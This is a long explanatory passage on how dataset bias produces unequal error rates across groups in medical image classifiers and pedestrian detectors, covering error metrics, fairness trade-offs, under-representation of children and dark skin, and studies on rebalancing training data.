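# Dataset bias in medical and driving image classifiers, and its unequal errors across groups

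## How image classifiers are trained and how their errors are counted by group

An image classifier is a program that classifies a picture by its content, for example by whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or whether someone is standing in the road ahead. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on large collections of labelled pictures. Dataset bias is a systematic difference between this training data and the people and conditions the system will be used on. The difference often affects groups unevenly, meaning people who share a recorded trait such as sex, age, race, skin tone or type of insurance, and the system can then make errors more often on some groups than on others. Researchers have found such unequal errors in software that classifies chest X-rays and skin photographs, and in pedestrian detectors for self-driving cars. As a result, a clinic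 may send a sick patient home, or a car may fail to detect a child.

### Training on the average

A network combines an image's pixels with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, to produce a score for each label, usually between 0 and 1. During training, a loss function compares the score with the correct label and returns a number that is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The training program averages this loss over many images, uses the gradient of that average to adjust each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this thousands of times. This is called empirical risk minimisation.

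*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes how developers usually split their images into three sets. They use a training set to fit the model's parameters, a validation set to check during training that the model is not merely memorising, and a test set to measure performance after training. All three sets normally come from the same collection, so a good test result shows that the model works on more images of the same kind, but the test will not reveal a flaw that runs through the whole collection.

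The trouble for small groups starts with the word "average". With two groups, A and B, the quantity that training lowers is

average loss = (A's share of the images × A's average loss) + (B's share × B's average loss).

If group A supplies 90% of the images and group B the rest, a parameter change that lowers A's loss by 1 unit and raises B's by 8 still lowers the average loss. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, call the result representation disparity, meaning high accuracy overall but low accuracy for a minority. Each group's contribution to the gradient is weighted by the same proportions as its loss. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026) applies the same algebra to the automated scoring of students' answers, and concludes that high-scoring English learners, who gave under 1% of all the answers, had a negligible influence on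 training.

Hashimoto and colleagues also give a toy case in which the model is a single number. Everyone in group A has the true value −1, everyone in group B has the value 1, and the loss is the squared distance between the model's number and the person's value. When the groups are equal in size, the best number, meaning the one with the lowest average loss, is 0, and each group has a loss of 1. If A makes up nine tenths of the data, the best number moves to −0.8. A's loss falls to 0.04 and B's rises to 3.24, while the average over everyone falls to 0.36. Using plain distance instead of squared distance is worse for B, because the best number moves to −1 as soon as A has any majority.

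A real network has many parameters instead of one, so it does not have to compromise between the groups in this way. If the same visual signs indicate a disease in both groups, changes that lower A's loss will tend to lower B's as well, and B's small share of the data does limited harm. Minimizing the average loss hurts B when the two groups need different rules, or when B has too few images for the network to learn its rule.

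### From a score to a decision

To turn a classifier's score into a yes-or-no answer, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system reports a disease or an object. The miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of real cases that the system fails to flag. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. Medical papers often report sensitivity, which is 100% minus the miss rate, and specificity, which is 100% minus the false alarm rate. Raising the threshold produces more misses and fewer false alarms, so choosing one for cancer screening means deciding how many unnecessary follow-up tests to accept to avoid one missed cancer.

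Chest X-ray datasets often include the label "no finding". A false positive for this label is a sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy, the reverse of the term's usual meaning. The underdiagnosis rate is the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model misclassifies this way.

An auditor who knows each person's group can compute any of these rates for each group. The error gap is the difference between two groups' rates, in percentage points. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 sick patients, 900 in group A and 100 in group B, and the model misses 90 in A and 30 in B. Its miss rate is 10% in A and 30% in B, an error gap of 20 points. The overall miss rate is 12%, which is close to A's rate and doesn't reveal how high B's is. An update that lowered A's miss rate to 8% but raised B's to 40% would lower the overall rate to 11.2%, so a developer who looked only at the overall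 rate could choose the wrong model.

Many papers instead report AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing models, but it can hide a gap in error rates between groups. For example, a model might give everyone in group B, sick or healthy, a score 0.2 lower than it gives comparable people in group A. B's AUC would be unaffected because the ordering within B stays the same, but many more of B's sick patients would fall below the threshold used for both groups.

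Checking calibration would catch that fault. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) define a score as calibrated if, within each group, a fraction *z* of the people who receive a score of *z* have the condition. Out of 100 women with a score of 0.3, about 30 should be ill, and the same for 100 men. Calibration alone is a weak guarantee, though. A model would pass if it gave every member of a group that group's overall disease frequency, but a doctor couldn't use it to tell which members of the group are ill.

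### When a box counts as a hit

A pedestrian detector has to locate people as well as recognise them. For each street image it returns a list of rectangles, each with a confidence score, and drops those that score below the threshold. Testers compare these predicted boxes with boxes that human annotators have drawn around the people in the test images. They compute the intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, count a person as detected when this overlap exceeds 50%, the standard rule in the field. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) matches each real person to at most one predicted box, then counts each unmatched person as a miss and each unmatched box as a false alarm.

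If the predicted box is the same size as the labelled box but shifted sideways, the overlap falls to the 50% threshold when the shift reaches a third of the box's width. That allows a shift of 20 pixels for an adult whose box is 60 pixels wide, but only 8 pixels for a child whose box is 24 pixels wide. An error of the same number of pixels is therefore more likely to count as a miss when the figure is small.

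A detector's miss rate can depend heavily on the threshold for counting a box. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians photographed in European cities. ALFNet, a network designed to detect pedestrians, missed 7% of them when every box counted, 34% at a threshold of 0.25, 44% at 0.5 and 61% at 0.75. Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose from 1% to 11% over the same range. A miss rate therefore means very little without its threshold, and the gap in error rates between groups may shrink or grow when the threshold changes.

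False alarms are harder to divide by group than misses, because a false alarm contains no person whose age or skin tone could be recorded. Khoshkdahan and colleagues restrict their fairness measure to misses for this reason. In the study by Li and colleagues, a box that looks like a false alarm might also contain a real person, because they labelled only people at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in plain view. When testers assess a detector as a whole, they usually account for false alarms with the log-average miss rate, which averages the miss rate at nine settings between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image. This allows them to rank detectors fairly but, like any overall average, does not measure differences between groups.

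Group error rates are also calculated from small numbers of examples. Brandao's *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) used a test set of 589 bounding boxes, 7% of which showed children. That is about 41 children, so one more missed child would raise the miss rate for children by more than two percentage points.

### Equal error rates, unequal reliability

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. Doctors can use it to estimate how likely a patient with a positive result is to be ill, which neither the miss rate nor the false alarm rate measures. It depends on how common the condition is. If a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in two groups, but 20% of one group and 5% of the other are ill, its positive predictive value is about 69% in the first group and 32% in the second.

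| | 20% ill | 5% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 200 | 50 |
| Sick people flagged | 180 | 45 |
| Healthy people | 800 | 950 |
| Healthy people flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Flagged people who are ill | 180 of 260 (69%) | 45 of 140 (32%) |

The false positive rate is the same in both groups, and so is the false negative rate. But a positive result is correct about two times in three in the first group and one time in three in the second, because the second group has more healthy people who could be wrongly flagged and fewer sick people to detect.

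Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this. The work concerned a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, but the equation holds for any yes-or-no test. With *p* for the share of the group that has the condition and PPV for the positive predictive value,

false alarm rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − miss rate).

For the second group to reach a PPV of 69% with the miss rate still at 10%, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to 2.1%. Positive results would then be equally reliable in both groups, but healthy people in the first group would be nearly five times as likely as those in the second to get a false alarm.

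Kleinberg and colleagues prove the general version for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups, no method can meet three conditions at once: calibration within each group, the same average score for sick people in both groups, and the same average score for healthy people in both groups. A method can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the condition is nearly as common in one group as in the other. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) avoids the contradiction by requiring calibration only of the scores and equal error rates only of the yes-or-no decisions based on them, but positive decisions remain unequally reliable, as in the table. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) show that if the two groups' data differ at all, no finite list of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair,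 because it will always fail some further criterion. They also show that approximate fairness is attainable, but that it reduces predictive power, and does so more when the groups differ more in how common the condition is.

Someone therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on how the result will be used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal miss rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a clinical score that a physician compares with their own threshold. For pedestrian detection, Brandao treats the miss rate as an intuitive indicator of safety risk, since missing a pedestrian can lead to a collision.

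### How a dataset can be biased

The simplest fault in a dataset is having too few images of some groups. *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues, 2023) reports extremely few children, wheelchair users or riders of personal mobility vehicles among more than 90,000 people annotated in six widely used driving datasets. Li and colleagues labelled four test sets themselves and counted 591 children among 20,115 people, just under 3%. Castro and colleagues give a hypothetical medical example, in which a prostate cancer model is trained on scans of mostly young research volunteers and then used on hospital patients in general.

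Collecting more images of the same kind would not fix some faults in a dataset. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, isolate these faults by asking what a perfect model would learn from the dataset. They divide the content of a medical image into signs of the disease and features that reveal the patient's group. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to a prediction of the label once the signs of disease are known. A dataset with too few images of one group can still pass this test, because the correct rule is the same for everyone and the model only lacks examples of how it applies to the underrepresented group. A dataset fails the test when group and label are linked in any of three ways, which Jones and colleagues call disparities of prevalence, presentation and annotation.

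Prevalence is how common the disease is in each group. One example is a model that predicts biopsy results from pictures of skin lesions. Its dataset includes only people who can get to a dermatology clinic. Because access to these clinics differs by race, the disease may appear more or less common in one racial group than it really is. A model trained on these data will then over- or underdiagnose that group when used elsewhere. Driving datasets have a similar problem with driving conditions, though there is no equally clear example for groups of people. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020), a driving dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, notes that its night scenes contain very few objects, so darkness itself predicts an empty road.

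A disparity of presentation occurs when the same condition looks different in different groups. Breast cancer, for example, looks different in men and women because their breast density differs. Referral habits can have a similar effect. If one region sends patients for ultrasound later than another, its scans will show more advanced disease. In driving images, the obvious difference is size. Li and colleagues found that children had smaller bounding boxes than adults, and that the pedestrians detectors missed also had small boxes.

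Annotation disparities arise when the labelling rule, or the quality of the labels, varies by group. Jones and colleagues describe a chest X-ray dataset whose labels are extracted from radiologists' reports by a language model. If the model is less accurate in Spanish than in English, patients at Spanish-speaking hospitals get worse labels. In driving data, the rule can exclude people altogether. The nuScenes detection task removed object classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations, including wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018) includes wheelchair users but labels them as "riders", separately from pedestrians. It also sets aside anyone under 20 pixels in size, a cutoff that children fall below at shorter distances than adults.

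These faults can occur together, and error rates alone are not enough to separate them. Camera-based detectors lost more than half of their average precision on the night images of nuScenes. Poor light changes how people look, night scenes contain fewer people, and annotators find them harder to label. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) illustrates how a gap between men and women in chest X-rays could likewise have any of the three origins: the data could include more sick men than sick women, one sex could be diagnosed later, or diagnostic habits could differ.

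The origin of a link between group and disease matters because some of these links are worth keeping. Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, and a model that reads brain scans should use it. Jones and colleagues propose a rough test: imagine an unbiased clinic and ask whether the link would still be there. If it would, ordinary training on the average error is appropriate, because the training data resemble the data the model will be used on. If the link comes from late referral or bad labels, the same training builds it into the model. An unfair difference in prevalence is an intermediate case, since targeted collection of new images may remove it. Telling fair links from unfair ones takes medical and ethical knowledge from outside the dataset, because the two can look identical in the images and labels.

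The training data can also differ in similar ways from the data the model sees in use, which is called distribution shift. Castro and colleagues include changes of equipment among these differences. In their hypothetical example, a prostate model trained on high-resolution research scans of mostly young patients might learn to treat image quality as a sign of cancer risk.

Bad labels also distort the measured error rates, because every error rate is calculated as if the labels were correct. If the labels record only 70 of the 100 sick patients in group B as sick, a model that reproduces the labels exactly has a measured miss rate of zero in that group but misses 30 sick patients.

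## When a group is rare in the training images

A network learns what a disease looks like from examples, and with few examples its estimate is noisy. The typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so an average over 100 patients has ten times the typical error of one over 10,000. The number of patients matters more than the number of images, because ten photographs of one person show mostly the same thing. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) removed repeat images of the same patient from a public archive of skin lesions, which left 35,884 of the 69,982 images.

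*An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* tests how software that outlines the prostate performs when trained on different shares of Black and White patients. The more Black patients the training set contained, the less the software's accuracy varied from one Black patient to the next. The gap in accuracy between Black and White patients was statistically significant only when the training set had no Black patients. The test used just 32 matched pairs, though, so it could easily have missed a small gap.

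A small group also contributes little to the average loss, so a single rule for everyone will suit the majority. For example, doctors diagnose an enlarged heart from its width relative to the chest. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* that children have relatively larger hearts than adults, so the cutoff for children is higher.

Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to one score for relative heart size. Healthy adults average 0 and adults with an enlarged heart average 2, while healthy children average 1 and children with an enlarged heart average 3. Scores vary around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and half the adults and half the children have an enlarged heart. The best threshold is 1 for adults and 2 for children. If the network can use only one threshold, the one that makes the fewest errors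 overall depends on the proportion of children among the patients.

| Training set | Threshold | Adults: false alarms, misses | Children: false alarms, misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% adults | 1.08 | 14%, 18% | 47%, 3% |
| 50% adults | 1.5 | 7%, 31% | 31%, 7% |
| Either, with a threshold for each group | 1 and 2 | 16%, 16% | 16%, 16% |

When one patient in ten is a child, nearly half of the healthy children get a false alarm. A balanced training set lowers that rate to 31%, but raises the miss rate for adults from 18% to 31%. Separate thresholds for children and adults work better for both groups. To use them, the network must recognise a child's X-ray, and the training set must include enough children to set their threshold correctly.

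Erdman and colleagues trained networks to detect enlarged hearts on four collections of mostly adult X-rays, set their thresholds on adult data, and then applied them to healthy children aged 10 or under at a hospital in Vietnam. The networks gave more false alarms for younger children, whichever collection they had trained on (correlation with age: −0.93). Adjusting the contrast of the children's images to match the adults' didn't fix this. Because all the children came from one hospital, a difference between hospitals is unlikely to explain the trend with age.

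This need not happen if the disease looks the same in both groups, because the same threshold is then best for everyone. Raumanns and colleagues describe a commercial skin cancer classifier whose training images came mostly from men. Sies and colleagues (2022) tested it on a balanced set and found no significant difference between its results for men and women. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the very large training set made up for the imbalance, but the same result would follow if skin cancer looks much alike in both sexes.

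### The 2020 experiment on men and women

The best-known evidence that rarity itself causes errors comes from Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*. They used ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients with labels for 14 diseases. They trained the DenseNet-121 network on sets in which women made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. Every split had 48,568 images, and the men's and women's portions contained the same number of images of each disease, so only the sex ratio changed. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits and measured AUC separately for men and women.

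Networks trained only on men did consistently worse on women than networks trained only on women, and vice versa. Even when a quarter of the training images came from the rarer sex, the average AUC for that sex across the diseases was significantly lower than with a balanced training set. Larrazabal and colleagues saw the same pattern with two other network designs and with a second dataset, CheXpert, which has 224,316 X-rays.

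They also found that a balanced training set worked about as well for each sex as one made up entirely of that sex. Men's images could replace half of the women's images without significantly worse results for women. This suggests that most signs of disease learned from one sex also apply to the other, and that a network needs a reasonable number of women's images rather than as many as possible.

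Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) later studied the same two X-ray collections in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* and concluded that imbalance was not the only cause of the gaps between men and women. In some of their tests, adding more women to the training set left the results for women unchanged or made them worse. They also tested whether anatomy caused the gaps, since the shadow of the breast can hide part of the lung even from a human radiologist, as *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes. They concluded that the main causes were peculiarities of each dataset rather than anatomy.

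### When balance matters

Whether a network can use a separate rule for each group depends on subgroup separability, which is how easily a model can tell from the image alone which group a person belongs to. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) introduced the idea to this field. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) derives it from the law of total probability. For two groups, A and B,

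P(disease | image) = P(disease | image, A) × P(A | image) + P(disease | image, B) × P(B | image).

If the image reveals the group, one of the two weights is close to 1 and the network can apply that group's own rule. If the image reveals little, the network has to blend the two rules, as with the single threshold for adults and children. The *Primer* measured separability for eleven pairings of a medical dataset with a trait such as age or sex. The AUC for recognising the group ranged from 0.642, not far above guessing, to 0.986.

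A network may recognise a patient's sex from a chest X-ray even though fluid around the lungs looks the same in men and women, so high separability doesn't mean that the groups need different rules. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) therefore use a narrower measure, latent separation. They take a network trained to detect the disease, give it images of patients from both groups with the same diagnosis, and compare the values in its next-to-last layer. The distance between the groups is 0 if these values have the same distribution in both and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap.

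They hypothesise that a group's share of the training data matters only as far as this distance is large. They prove part of this. If the distance is at most ε and two models differ only in the mix of groups used to retrain their last layer, then

difference in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy.

If the distance ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy is equal, a group's accuracy can differ by at most two percentage points. The bound is loose at the distances actually measured. In a trial on handwritten digits, even randomly chosen groups were roughly 0.085 apart, which allows a difference of 17 points. Support for the hypothesis comes mainly from the experiments.

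For each trait, Alloula and colleagues built 11 training sets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points from one set to the next. They retrained networks on these sets to detect fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays, and malignant lesions in HAM10000, a collection of skin images. The table gives the estimated change in a group's balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, as its share rises from 0% to 100%.

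| Trait that divides the groups | Chest X-rays (points) | Skin images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the images | not tested | +12.9 |
| Place of the lesion on the body | not tested | +8.2 |
| Frontal or side view | +3.4 | not tested |
| Portable or fixed scanner | +2.6 | not tested |
| Age | +0.9 | +4.9 |
| Sex | +0.4 | +5.8 |
| Private or other insurance | +0.3 | not tested |
| White or non-white | −0.3 | not tested |
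| Random split | 0.0 | −1.0 |

Rebalancing the chest X-rays by sex, race or insurance had almost no effect, while rebalancing by view or scanner type had a modest one. In the skin images, rebalancing by sex or age had an effect, but a smaller one than rebalancing by image source. The skin networks were retrained on only 3,184 images, compared with 22,353 for the chest networks, so the smaller dataset may explain part of the difference between the skin and chest results.

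Alloula and colleagues also tested whether the usual reasons for rebalancing predict how much a group gains from extra images. These reasons are that the group was rare in the original training data, that the model was initially less accurate on it, or that the disease was unusually common or rare in it. None of them predicted the gain in every dataset. Latent separation was a better predictor, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.93 when the team retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch.

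They then tried the idea on two foundation models, large general-purpose networks each trained on over a million images. Balancing the retraining data by sex or race had little effect, but balancing it by view or scanner type raised accuracy by two to three points.

The tiny effect of sex in these chest X-rays doesn't refute Larrazabal and colleagues' findings. Even the version retrained without women's X-rays had first trained on a random sample of both sexes. The experiment also covered one disease instead of 14. When Alloula and colleagues trained networks from scratch or retrained every layer, a group's share of the training data affected its loss up to ten times as strongly as when they retrained only the last layer. Dividing people into white and non-white could also hide effects in smaller ethnic groups. A group whose results don't depend on its share can still have a high error rate,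 but more images of the same kind won't lower it.

Raumanns and colleagues assembled sets of skin lesion images with exact ratios of men to women and of younger to older patients, then tested the networks on a balanced set. The gaps in performance between the sexes came mainly from the training mix. Unlike Larrazabal and colleagues, they got the best results from training sets of a single sex. The age mix made much less difference. Networks did best on the youngest patients even when the training set was mostly older people, so rarity can't explain that gap.

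*Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* found an effect of age by comparing two models trained on eye photographs from different cohorts. People under 40 made up 28% of one cohort and 1.5% of the other, while people over 70 made up 4% and 52%. In detecting diabetic eye disease, the model trained on the younger cohort had an AUC 0.073 higher than the other model in young patients and 0.047 lower in old ones. The cohorts surely differed in more than age, but age is the most likely explanation because the two models did about equally well on middle-aged patients, who were common in both cohorts.

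### Who is missing from medical image collections

Much research on medical classifiers uses public datasets, many of them from competitions in which teams try to get the best score on the same images. In *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness*, Reinke, Christodoulou and colleagues (2025) examined 458 competition tasks from 2018 to 2023. They found American data in 70% of the tasks, Chinese data in 16%, German data in 13%, South American data in 1.3% and African data in 1.0%. Relative to population, North America was overrepresented almost 16-fold, while Africa had about a tenth of its proportional share. These figures count tasks rather than patients, so they don't show how many Africans are in the data. At least half of the tasks drew on a single medical centre.

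Counts for particular types of scan show a similar pattern. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (2025) traces about three quarters of the public datasets to the United States, Canada and Europe, and finds none from most of Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a 2023 review of 110 MRI datasets, none of which came from a low- or middle-income country. Some African collections exist, but they are small. *Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (2026) uses two. One contains brain scans of 50 people in Nigeria, and the other contains 146 scans from several sub-Saharan centres but gives no ages or sexes. Eye imaging is less skewed. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that a quarter of the 192 datasets used to test commercial eye software came from low- and middle-income countries.

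The latest count of children is from April 2026, when Hua and colleagues published the final version of the study by Erdman and colleagues. They reviewed 203 public datasets, of which 135 had usable information on age, according to *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Children made up 6,026 of the 512,608 patients in these, or 1.2%. The ratio of adult to child images in public datasets was 128 to 1 for X-rays, 298 to 1 for MRI and 317 to 1 for CT. Ultrasound had the smallest gap, about 6 to 1, according to *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026), a summary by Cincinnati Children's, the hospital that led the study.

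Children are about 22% of the US population but have only about 4% of its imaging examinations, so medical imaging datasets underrepresent them roughly 19-fold relative to their share of the population and three- to fourfold relative to their share of examinations. The

 second comparison is fairer to the people who assemble datasets, since they can only collect scans that hospitals make. But the absolute number also matters for training, and 6,026 children spread over every organ and type of scan leaves very few for any one disease. Driving datasets also have too few children.

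Combining datasets can make the problem harder to see. Erdman and colleagues found 16 datasets that repackage older ones. For eight of these, the original data included patients' ages, and all eight omit the ages. MedSAM, a general-purpose model for outlining structures in medical images, was trained on 26 public datasets with an estimated 14 children among 8,508 patients.

Race is harder still to count, because most datasets don't record it. *Radiologists Share Tips to Prevent AI Bias*, from the Radiological Society of North America, cites an earlier study in which only 17% of 23 public chest X-ray datasets reported race or ethnicity. Of the 192 eye datasets, 21% did. *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer’s disease datasets* found that 12 of 24 datasets reported ethnicity. In those 12, White participants often made up more than 80% of the total, and the highest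 share of Black participants was 19%. Collections of skin photographs are well known to have too few images of dark skin.

### Adding images from another hospital

Adding data from another source can fail to help a rare group, even when the new images are good, partly because it can shrink the group's share of the training set. Suppose a hospital has 20,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 (5%) show children, and adds 30,000 from a second hospital, of which 300 show children. It now has 1,300 images of children, but their share has fallen to 2.6%. The extra 300 images help if the network can use a separate rule for children, but if it has to use one rule for everyone, that rule shifts further towards fitting adults.

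Adding images from a new source can make a classifier worse for a rare group even if all the new images come from that group. In the heart size example, the best single threshold for a balanced training set of 1,000 adults and 1,000 children was 1.5. If a second hospital contributes 2,000 children, but its scanner makes every heart look one unit smaller, its healthy children average 0 and its sick children 2, the same as adults at the first hospital. Training on the combined set lowers the threshold to 1.22, and the false alarm rate for healthy children at the first hospital rises from 31% to 41%, even though the training set now has three times as many children. The network could avoid this only by recognising which scanner took each image, but it might then use the hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

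Real images from different sources can differ enough to affect a network's performance. In the skin images that Alloula and colleagues studied, the source had a larger effect than sex or age. A network was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. Raumanns and colleagues tested their skin networks on smartphone photographs from Brazil and magnified images from Italy, and found that both overall performance and the gaps between groups changed with the dataset. A gap between groups that developers have closed at one hospital may therefore reopen at another.

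Shen and colleagues (2024) and Hulkund and colleagues (2025), both cited by Alloula and colleagues, each found that a model meant for one particular setting can work better when trained on a well-chosen part of the available data than on all of it. Neither result is specifically about rare groups, and Alloula and colleagues changed only the mix within a fixed number of images, leaving the effect of adding new ones to future work. Until someone tests that, a hospital that wants to know whether outside data helps its patients from rare groups would have to train with and without it and compare the error rates on those patients.

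## Skin disease that looks different on light and dark skin

Skin gets most of its colour from melanin, a brown pigment in the outer layer, and haemoglobin, the red pigment in the blood beneath. Inflammation widens small blood vessels, which turns light skin red. Doctors rely on this redness, called erythema, to diagnose eczema, psoriasis and rosacea and grade their severity. On dark skin the same inflammation may look violet, grey or brown, because melanin absorbs light of every visible colour and hides much of the change in the blood (Aoki, Wong and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Erythema and Skin Tone Variation in Cutaneous Rashes*).

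A rough calculation shows how much melanin can hide the redness of inflammation. Blood absorbs green light, so suppose the layer that contains it reflects 50% of green light when healthy and 40% when inflamed. The light crosses the melanin twice, on the way in and out. If the melanin in lighter skin lets 80% through each time, the skin reflects 32% when healthy and 26% when inflamed, a drop of 6 points. If the melanin in darker skin lets 30% through, the figures are 4.5% and 3.6%, a drop of less than 1 point. The relative change is a fifth in both cases, so an instrument can still measure inflammation that is hard to see.

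Aoki and colleagues used a handheld colour meter on 44 patients with rashes at a Florida clinic. Patients with darker skin had higher redness readings than those with lighter skin, the opposite of what doctors usually see. But the readings also rose with melanin on healthy skin, so they may partly reflect pigment rather than redness. Only one patient had the darkest skin type.

How skin tone changes a disease's appearance depends on the disease. *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ring-shaped rash of Lyme disease is red or pink on light skin but may be brown, black, purple or off-white on dark skin. Lichen planus, an itchy rash known for its violet colour, looks more typical on dark skin and can be pink or red on light skin. Inflammation also leaves dark marks, more often on darker skin.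 These marks last months to years, according to *The Genetics and Evolution of Human Pigmentation*. Doctors can mistake active psoriasis for one of these old marks.

A network trained on images that show Lyme disease only as a red ring has therefore not learned the signs it needs to recognize the disease on dark skin. The mix of skin cancer types also differs with skin tone. Melanoma of the palms, soles and nails makes up a larger proportion of melanomas in people with darker skin, as Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) note in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*.

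### Labelling skin tone from a photograph

Most studies of skin classifiers divide patients by the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). Dermatologists developed it to judge a patient's sensitivity to sunlight before ultraviolet treatment, and they often consider hair and eye colour as well as skin. The original scale describes types I to IV as white and puts all brown and black skin in types V and VI. The Monk scale has ten tones and was made for computer vision. *FACET* (2023), a collection of photographs for testing image software on different groups of people, uses the Monk scale because the Fitzpatrick scale distinguishes too few dark tones.

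Software can also calculate tone from the colours in an image. The usual measure is the individual typology angle,

angle = arctan((L* − 50)/b*),

where L* is lightness from 0 to 100 and b* is how yellow the skin is. An angle above 55° counts as very light and one below −30° as dark. Disease can distort this measure. In Aoki and colleagues' patients, healthy skin on the inner arm averaged 34°, which is "intermediate", but the rashes averaged 6°, which is "brown", two categories darker.

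*Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of assigning Fitzpatrick types to 460 photographs of skin disease. Crowds of paid online workers agreed with three dermatologists about as well as the dermatologists agreed with each other. An algorithm based on the typology angle did significantly worse. The crowds were less reliable on the roughly 9% of images where they disagreed most among themselves.

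Even careful human labels of skin tone are only approximate. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators using the Monk scale chose the same tone for 38.8% of images and were within one tone of each other for 88%. Lighting can make skin look lighter or darker, and annotators also disagree about what to judge. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), photographers tended to judge the skin in the picture, while some dermatologists tried to infer the colour of skin not exposed to the sun. Close-ups of lesions are especially hard to label, since annotators in *Skin Deep* (2023) agreed less on patches of skin than on faces.

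Random errors in labelling skin type make the gap in error rates between groups look smaller. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of cancers on light skin and 30% on dark skin, and a fifth of the cancers in each labelled group really belong to the other. The measured miss rates are then 14% and 26%, so a 20-point gap appears to be 12 points. Comparing only the lightest and darkest skin types reduces this problem, because annotators seldom confuse them.

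### How few images show dark skin

Most public skin image datasets don't record skin tone. Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, found 21 openly available datasets with 106,950 images. Age was available for 76% of the images, Fitzpatrick skin type for 2.1% and ethnicity for 1.3%. Of the 14 datasets that gave a country of origin, 11 came entirely from Europe, North America and Oceania. Among the images with a recorded skin type, ten showed type V and one showed type VI, the two darkest types, according to the medical news site MDedge.

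Larger collections labelled by skin type have appeared since, but they are still rare. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024), in *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, found that only three of 54 public datasets recorded skin type. Of those three, Fitzpatrick 17k has 635 images of type VI skin among 16,577, and PAD-UFES-20, from Brazil, has one. Milk10K, a 2025 collection that Frederickson and colleagues used, grades skin tone in six steps, and only 111 of its 5,240 lesions are in the two darkest.

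Private collections can be just as unbalanced. Groh and colleagues' 2022 paper describes a diagnostic system for general practitioners whose training set included only 46 images of type VI skin, or 0.3% of the total. Because skin cancer is less common in people with dark skin, they would be rare even in a collection that accurately represented a clinic's cancer patients. Some developers add synthetic images to make up for the shortage.

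### The Diverse Dermatology Images study

Until 2022 no public dataset had biopsy-confirmed skin cancers on dark skin, so nobody could use public data to test published classifiers on such cancers. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics had biopsied between 2010 and 2020. The biopsies showed which lesions were cancer. Two dermatologists confirmed each patient's Fitzpatrick type using notes from the in-person visit as well as photographs, which avoids many of the labelling problems above.

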